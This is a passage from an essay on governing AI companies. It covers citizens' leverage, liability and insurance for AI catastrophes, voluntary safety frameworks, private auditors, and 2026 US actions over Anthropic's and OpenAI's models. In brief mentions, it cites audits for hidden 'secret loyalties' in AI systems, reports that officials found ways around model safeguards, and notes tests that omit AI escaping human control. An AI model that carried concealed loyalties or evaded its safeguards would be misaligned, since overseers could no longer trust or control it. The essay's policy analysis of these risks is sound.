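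### Votes, taxes and ownership

People can hold power without doing work that anyone needs. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and no fighting, yet governments spend a large part of their budgets on pensions, partly because pensioners vote. Shareholders have power over managers because courts uphold their legal rights and police enforce the rulings. Citizens' votes could likewise keep their power after their labour lost its value. AI might even help, because it can carry out a law that a human official would quietly ignore.

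This is a good reply to anyone who thinks power follows directly from economic usefulness, but it is less reassuring about a society where almost nobody is useful to the government. Pensioners have working children, and workers support pensions because they expect to retire. Shareholders rely on judges and police officers who would lose their own pay and safety if the law broke down. Legal rights last when overturning them takes the cooperation of many people, and AI could reduce how many are needed.

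Governments could keep people's incomes up by taxing AI companies or owning part of them. Taxing these companies should be easier in one way than taxing workers, because data centres are as hard to hide as the stored wheat that early tax collectors looked for. But companies can still move their profits abroad.

In the table's row with nine machine workers per person, wages are 6% of output. A 30% tax on the other 94% would raise about 28% of output. If the government distributed all of this revenue, the payments would be nearly five times people's wages and make up more than four-fifths of their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". People would regain their income but not their bargaining power, and the government could use the payments to control them.

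How much power such payments give people depends on who can stop the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the vetoed money. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised the full amount, but the legislature kept paying less. A public fund, such as one holding government shares in AI companies, would leave citizens in the same position unless the law gave them a firm claim to its income. Shares in citizens' own names would be harder to take away, as long as courts still protected property.

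AI can also strengthen citizens directly. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes software that tracks which companies lobbied for a bill and what they changed in it, and digital advocates that tell lawmakers what individual voters want. Cheap legal advice from AI might let a tenant challenge a housing ministry that could previously outspend her. The ministry will have AI as well, so she would still need a court that can hear the case quickly and a model that the government can't switch off. Open-weight models would be harder to switch off.

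### States that become too weak

Most of these arguments assume that AI makes the state stronger. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push a country out of the narrow corridor in either direction.

AI could make a state despotic by improving surveillance and making administration more obedient. An official who decides welfare claims can make an exception or delay a cruel instruction, whereas software can apply the instruction to everyone at once. A state could also lose authority if companies and private groups use AI better than it does. If people get faster justice from a company's AI arbitrator than from a court, and better protection from a private security system than from the police, they may see little reason to pay taxes or obey officials.

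This is an important objection to the idea that everyone will be safer if everyone has powerful AI. Citizens need enough power to restrain the government, but if armed groups or large companies become more powerful than the government, they may rule in its place, as the alliance of courts did in Mogadishu. Bullock and his co-authors don't show whether an unrestrained government or a weak one is the greater danger, and the answer probably differs between a rich autocracy and a poor country whose government already struggles to collect taxes.

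### Keeping rulers dependent

A state stays accountable when its rulers need many people's cooperation to keep power and those people can refuse together. Until now, much of this dependence has arisen without design, because rulers needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI removes that need, people will have to create the dependence deliberately, mainly by dividing control over the AI systems that governments rely on.

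Davidson and his co-authors offer the most direct way to do this: AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, independent audits for secret loyalties, and rules that stop a few people from keeping the most capable systems to themselves. An audit might miss a well-hidden loyalty, so an army would also be safer if it bought AI from several companies. Those who trust in votes and law want stronger checks on the military chain of command and better taxes on capital. Bullock and his co-authors want agencies to keep people in positions where they can oversee and correct automated decisions.

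Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major company decisions AI makes. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They admit that most such limits are stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't.

Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible by building AI tools that help workers instead of replacing them. They would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, speed up courts and legislatures, and prepare a public fund that pays citizens directly. They also want heavy spending on defences against AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks, because they expect frightened voters to accept a dangerous concentration of power after a disaster. They want to spread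 AI widely, which conflicts with Bullock, Hammond and Krier's fear of a state too weak to govern. Better defences would only partly resolve this conflict.

Most of these safeguards need a government to accept limits on itself. Citizens are more likely to win them while the government still needs their taxes and their work.

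## Can private institutions make AI companies safe?

People who doubt that governments will accept such limits have reason to look elsewhere for protection, and private rules have worked in some demanding markets. In Cato Unbound, the economist Edward Stringham describes how London's stockbrokers did business in the eighteenth century, when the courts refused to enforce most of their contracts, by writing defaulters' names on a blackboard. In 2001, fraudsters were stealing more than $10 million a month from PayPal, whose revenue was then $14 million a year. The FBI was little help, so PayPal built its own system to spot suspicious payments and suspend accounts.

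PayPal had a strong incentive to solve the problem because it bore the losses itself. An AI company would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. The market solution is to make the company pay for the rest through liability and insurance.

### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will keep spending on safety until another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm. The company chooses the precautions itself, which is an advantage when it understands its technology better than the government does.

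Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, which is somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion. A court could order the firm to pay for all the harm, but the firm can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. This is called the judgment-proof problem.

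| | For everyone | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Gain from halving the risk | $500 billion | $5 billion |

If halving the risk cost $50 billion, it would be a bargain for the world, but the firm would lose $45 billion by doing it.

The problem also exists on a much smaller scale. In a 2019 article, the economist Judson Boomhower reported that when Texas made oil and gas producers post a financial guarantee against environmental damage, 6% of them left the industry at once, mostly small firms with poor environmental records. He also reported that the producers that stayed took more care.

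### What compulsory insurance repairs

Insurance solves the judgment-proof problem only if it is compulsory, because a firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. The insurer then charges the firm for the risk every year, before anything has gone wrong. It can also inspect the firm, and raise its premium or refuse cover if the firm is careless.

But insurers can run out of money too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. If the firm in the example bought that much on top of its own assets, a fair premium would be 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. Its expected payment would rise from $10 billion to $10.2 billion, still only about 1% of the expected harm. A policy for the other $99 trillion would cost about $990 billion, nearly everything the firm is worth, and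 nobody could sell it, because all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion.

Compulsory insurance is more useful against disasters that cost billions. Trout argues that the largest technology companies could pay damages on that scale, and that the race for market share distorts their decisions more than limits on their ability to pay. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. An insurer can help counter this competitive pressure because it gains nothing when a customer releases a model before its rivals do.

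The effect of mandatory insurance depends largely on what the law requires. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects little from a rule that makes many companies carry about $100 million of cover but lets insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would satisfy it through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. He would instead require the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and ban captives. Since few insurers would offer that much, the companies would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to force insurers to pool the risk.

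Either body would almost certainly be a monopoly. Trout considers this an advantage, because a single insurer keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. He also warns that a monopoly insurer can limit its payouts by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, would remove that incentive.

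This version of the market answer leaves daily inspection to private experts, but it still relies heavily on the state. It needs courts to assign blame, a legislature to compel the purchase, and a monopoly that the state has helped to create.

### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers prefer losses that are accidental, limited in size and possible to estimate, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). Catastrophic AI risks fail at least the last two criteria. They are also correlated, because one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of insured businesses on the same day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses access through direct connections.

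Many older insurance policies cover AI by accident because their general terms never mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance wrote their own exclusions. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients hadn't checked. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

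A few insurers sold AI policies covering risks such as false answers, leaked data and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million, one four-hundredth of Trout's commercial ceiling. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not even fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

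*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that businesses will hesitate to use AI if they can't insure against its risks. The retreat may improve safety by discouraging reckless uses, but insurers that exclude AI no longer have any reason to inspect it.

Insurers have made new technologies safer before. In 1894, worried about fires from electrical equipment, they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested products and certified the safe ones. No law required its mark, but building codes later relied on it. Because electrical fires happen every day, the insurers soon learned which precautions worked. Insurers can't wait for catastrophes to provide such data, so nuclear insurers employed engineers to inspect plants. Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s these insurers could rate the risk of nuclear incidents with remarkable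 accuracy. AI insurers would have to do the same with systems that change every few months.

### Apocalypse insurance

No insurance policy can compensate people after everyone is dead. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, therefore proposed that AI companies pay people in advance. His essay appeared under the name So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, and argues from premises that many libertarians accept:

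1. Nobody may take or destroy other people's lives or property without their consent.
2. Someone who risks doing so, without being able to pay for the damage, is committing a kind of theft.
3. AI companies are risking everyone's lives, and could not pay anyone afterwards.
4. So they must buy people's consent now, at a price that reflects the danger, or stop.

Soares thinks the danger is so great that no company could afford the price. The argument thus uses property rights to justify strict limits on AI, without assuming that regulators are wise.

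Libertarians disagree about the second step. Rothbard rejected Nozick's case for banning risky ways of enforcing rights, and he would probably have rejected this proposal too, unless the danger amounted to an attack. A comment collected in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* suggests that a danger can amount to an attack, since someone who finds a neighbour's written plans to poison him may act before he is poisoned. Unlike the neighbour, though, AI companies say they are trying not to kill anyone.

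Nobody knows what price to charge, either. One commenter valued the world at 20 years of its output, or about $2,000 trillion, and used an estimate from skilled forecasters that AI had a 0.38% chance of causing an apocalypse by 2100. Spread over 77 years, the bill would be

$2,000 trillion × 0.0038 / 77 ≈ $100 billion a year.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. At 10%, the same calculation gives about $2.6 trillion a year. The AI industry might survive the earlier bill, but not this one. Whoever picks the estimate therefore decides whether frontier AI is legal. Several commenters feared that lawmakers would abuse this power.

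Some people would not accept a large risk of death for any sum, and a single refusal could block a project that everyone else wanted. A company might also offer to pay with a share of the wealth its future AI will create, which would cost it nothing today. Somebody must also stop companies that refuse to pay, and one commenter asked why that enforcer would not be a state.

Soares replied that he was stating a principle, not proposing a policy. He doubts that the world could run such a scheme, and favours a shutdown of AI development enforced jointly by states. Although the essay doesn't give market anarchists a workable substitute for the state, it does undermine the claim that believers in free markets must oppose limits on AI. The case for those limits depends mainly on the size of the risk.

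### Voluntary promises

AI companies already limit themselves through safety frameworks. These are published policies that name dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company will add before it trains or releases a model with that ability. A framework can be more detailed than a law, and the company can change it quickly, either to reflect new research or to weaken the safeguards.

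Suppose two companies must each decide whether to delay a release for testing. Their customers are worth 20 in total. If both companies test or both skip testing, each gets 10. If only one skips, it gets 16 and its rival gets 4. Each untested release also creates a risk of disaster that costs each company 3. The table lists company A's result first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
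| A skips | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

Each company does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does, so both skip it and get 4 each instead of 10. The table leaves out everyone else's losses, which could be far larger. A penalty of more than 3 for skipping would make testing the better choice in every case.

Each company could also punish a rival for skipping tests by abandoning its own for good. The formula for collusion among protection agencies gives a threshold of (13 − 10)/(13 − 4), or 0.33, which is easy to meet if each company can see what the other does. But outsiders often can't see how thoroughly a company has tested a model, and a third company can enter without having promised anything. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), the three leaders are now cooperating on safety. An agreement among them to delay releases might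 break antitrust law, because it could also keep prices up.

Companies' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 fits the table fairly well:

- **Kept.** In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, as its framework required, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some of its own staff.
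- **Loosened.** In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly.
- **Missed.** xAI promised a final safety framework by May 2025 and published it in August.
- **Dropped.** In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful competitors carried on.

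OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their competitors' behaviour as a reason for weakening their promises. The frameworks still had some value. Anthropic's framework led it to add safeguards that cost money, and outsiders could notice the broken promises only because the companies had published them. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic also delayed training its next model in November 2026. It did this after dropping the pledge, so a company can hold back without a binding promise. But it also asked for mandatory checks on AI, which would bind its rivals too.

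### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments require every AI company to hire a licensed private regulator, but let the company choose which one. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, and license regulators to secure it. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's target, and could pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models.

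Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem is and how to reduce it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that the auditors regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

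A government could run a market for AI regulators in the same way, but it would give up some of the competition that was meant to produce better methods. It would also need staff who could repeat a private regulator's tests and recognise a bad regulator. Hadfield and Clark's plan therefore reduces the state capacity needed to regulate AI, but doesn't eliminate it. Measuring the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

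Trout and colleagues describe a milder proposal in which the checks would be voluntary. The government would license independent organisations to verify AI products, and courts would presume that a company had taken proper care if its product passed. This gives companies a good reason to join, but it also makes lenient verification more harmful, because victims of a badly checked product would find it harder to win in court.

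Illinois has adopted part of the idea. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Like Hadfield and Clark's plan, the law makes companies submit to checks by private experts. But companies write their own safety frameworks, as they do under the California and New York laws, so the law doesn't create competing regulators with the power to set rules. An auditor can catch a company violating its framework but can't do much if the framework itself is weak. The Gujarat results suggest that how well the audits work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

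### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power is probably the best example of an industry that regulated itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran the country's other reactors realised that one careless operator could destroy public support for all of them, and before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about them in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

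The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced engineers, many on loan from other plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public, which makes staff more willing to talk openly. Chief executives used to hear the grades at a private meeting in front of their peers, and few wanted to rank last. Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO was not responsible for the whole drop, because the government also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

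Embarrassment was not always enough to make owners act. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter about its managers, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had seen the problems first, but the owner acted only after the regulator used its power to close the plant.

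The state also helped give each reactor owner a financial stake in the safety of the others' reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident. The reactor owners together cover about the next $13 billion, no matter whose reactor has the accident, and the government backs them. The industry's own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, added to the pressure by requiring its customers to belong to INPO.

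AI companies share some of these conditions. Only a few are at the frontier, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. But most American power companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so they could tell INPO about their mistakes and teach each other their methods without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety technique may reveal how a model works. An AI version of INPO would probably need even more support from a regulator, because its members would have more to lose by being open with each other.

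## Can governments control AI companies?

The owner of Peach Bottom obeyed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because the commission could keep its reactors shut. To control AI companies, a government needs the same ability to make them obey. It also has to know enough to give sensible orders, and it needs safeguards that stop companies or officials from using its power for their own benefit. In 2026 the American government got AI companies to obey, sometimes within hours. There is much weaker evidence that it knew what to order or that anything reliably prevented misuse.

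### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that governments face with new technologies. While a technology is young, governments can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people can see the harm, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

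One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and carmakers and refineries then designed their products around it. The American government started to phase it out in the 1970s but did not ban it in fuel for ordinary cars until 1996. Some scientists had warned about lead poisoning as early as 1925, so ignorance was only part of the problem. The government had also let the industry keep selling the product until someone proved it was harmful.

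Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A strict rule now would prevent the danger but cost 10 in lost benefits. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is safe and 150 if it isn't. The government could also spend 2 now on inspectors and incident reports, which would let it act sooner and reduce the cost of a dangerous technology from 150 to 50.

| Policy | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Expected cost |
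|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 150 | 15 |
| Prepare, then decide | 2 | 52 | 7 |

With these costs, preparing is the best policy when the chance of danger is between 2% and 16%. Above 16%, the strict rule is better. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends something like the third policy, which it calls "radical optionality". It wants governments to add safety measures that barely slow innovation, so that they can still make good decisions later. Collingridge likewise advised governments to prefer choices that are easy to reverse. Both proposals depend on some warning before the worst happens. Inspectors will arrive too late if the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible catastrophe.

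### What officials can know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which ship is sailing half empty this week. No planner can collect it in time, but prices let people act on it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it even if few of them know why it is scarce.

This is a strong objection to officials deciding how people should use AI, because no ministry could judge thousands of uses in hospitals, farms and law firms. It is weaker against officials testing frontier models, because a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about those models' dangers, and a government could in principle collect it. Prices are also little help here, because most of the harm would fall on people who neither make nor buy the models.

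In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, former US Navy secretary Danzig (2022) compares regulators with what they regulate. Markets reduce the world to prices, bureaucracies reduce it to entries on forms, and computers reduce it to bits. All three can handle far more information than one person can, but they miss whatever their inputs leave out. For example, if a regulator uses a form to ask an AI company whether it has tested its models for biological weapons risks, the answer will be "yes" whether the test was careful or careless.

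Danzig thinks officials should supervise AI systems much as they supervise junior colleagues, with probation, audits and gradual promotion, because one test before release can't show how a changing system will behave in new situations. This would take many skilled people, but by his rough estimate, societies put far more into developing the technology than into training its users, and far more into training users than into training regulators.

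### Who gains from regulation

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation usually "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". If a rule costs 300 million people $1 each and gives three companies $100 million each, few people will bother to fight it, but each company could spend millions lobbying for it and still profit. Stigler pointed out that the federal airline regulator had not allowed a single new airline onto the main national routes since it was created in 1938.

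Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones objected. Politics can therefore sometimes reverse regulatory capture, the tendency of regulators to serve the industries they oversee. Officials can also exploit an industry. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can threaten an industry with costly rules and then accept favours for not imposing them. A government with wide discretion over AI companies could serve their interests or extract favours from them in this way.

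### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic would not let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, after months of negotiations failed, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, under two laws. Trump banned the whole government from using its products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

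The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could make Claude fail during a military operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Both concerns are reasonable. An elected government can hardly let a supplier decide which lawful missions its army carries out, but the supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to an unlawful mission.

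The courts disagreed. On August 28, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

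The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. If they do, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence work, but could not order contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. Any customer may refuse a product whose limits it dislikes, but only a state can also forbid other companies to deal with the seller. Courts therefore most need to supervise that power.

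### A voluntary review

Officials had also begun to worry about what the newest models could do. In April Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good enough at finding software flaws to help criminals attack computer networks. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on reviewing such models, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that a few last-minute calls had been enough to stop the order, even though it included no compulsory powers.

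Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
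3. Developers and officials together choose the partners who get early access.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. The May draft had allowed 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The companies therefore had considerable influence but did not get everything they asked for.

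Even this mild order was a major change for an administration that had taken a hands-off approach (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It could also give officials knowledge they lacked, but only about hacking, because its test does not cover biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for companies to prepare their models for it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is any good.

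### The June export controls

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Fable was a limited version for the public, and only selected partners could use Mythos. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick relied on laws that let the government restrict exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline the day Lutnick sent the letter.

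The June 2 order had not prevented this, because it did not change the departments' existing legal powers. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) calls the document an "is-informed" letter. Officials can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence, without having to publish a rule for everyone.

The administration's reason was that people could get around the models' safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, says officials had reportedly found ways to do so. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official says the company's response had damaged the government's trust. If the danger was real, speed mattered, because a public model can help attackers from the day it is released.

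Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and complained that the letter did not specify the security concern. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

It is doubtful that the government had the facts. Schneider reports that the directive apparently followed a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which had studied Fable's weaknesses. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and also makes its own models, so it was well informed but had a stake in the outcome. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found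 no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company and may not have seen everything the officials saw, but the government could have answered him by publishing its evidence.

On June 26 the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable stayed offline, although Anthropic had designed it as the safer version. Still, a powerful model available only to a few vetted defenders can be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can use. The administration lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

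American law already allows quick action subject to a check. A federal judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit on the June directive would have required officials to defend it before a judge by June 26.

### Choosing who gets access

On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. The company said it was acting at the government's request and didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

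By July this looked less like an exception. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes two people who said that officials were choosing which companies and public bodies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI needed approval for their lists of early partners, though the White House called participation voluntary. AI companies had a good reason to take part, because they had seen Anthropic lose two models for up to 18 days.

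The review rules were also hard to examine. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large companies had seen a preview, but most open-source developers had not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the companies already in the lead. A coalition of groups from the left and right demanded that the White House publish the framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the list of trusted partners, which many companies wanted to join.

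Early access to a new model is valuable. A bank that gets it a month before its rivals can repair its software first, and a security company can sell better protection. Officials who hand out such advantages in private could reward their allies, as McChesney would predict. These reports do not show that anyone did so, but secret rules would make it hard to detect such favoritism.

The American government's power to command AI companies proved greater than is commonly thought. In *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Danzig's work, the economist Bill Janeway argues that American state capacity has dissolved and that constraining AI would take a long effort to rebuild it. He has a better case about the government's ability to find out what is happening, since officials apparently needed a company to alert them to Fable's weaknesses.

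The companies that obeyed government orders had headquarters, staff and investors in the United States. The Commerce Department has little power over a developer in China, and it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Because open-weight models are about three months behind the leading models, controls on American companies may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, though even a short delay gives defenders time to repair their systems.

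### California and New York

The states have taken the slower route of passing public laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

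These laws mainly address the government's lack of knowledge. Officials can learn from a report within days about a failure that a company might otherwise have kept to itself. But neither law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, nor do the Illinois audits.

The laws' history offers some evidence of capture. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the limit down to $1 million. That limit is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. Still, a company trying to keep out newcomers would not have chosen these rules, because the revenue threshold exempts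 most newcomers.

### The proposals in Congress

Congress has not decided what powers the federal government should have over AI companies. As of December 4, 2026, none of the three main proposals had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

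| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to outsiders, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

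Any of these would partly answer the complaint that no law governed the choices made in June and July. But a law gives a company real protection only if it requires officials to give reasons and lets a court review those reasons. The regulator would also be part of the department that sent the June letter, so a lot would depend on how independent it was of the secretary.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies would do the most to improve what governments know about them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear plant and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators would need similar rotation, and enough pay to keep companies from hiring them away. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, a long time in this industry.

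### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his call for a slowdown.

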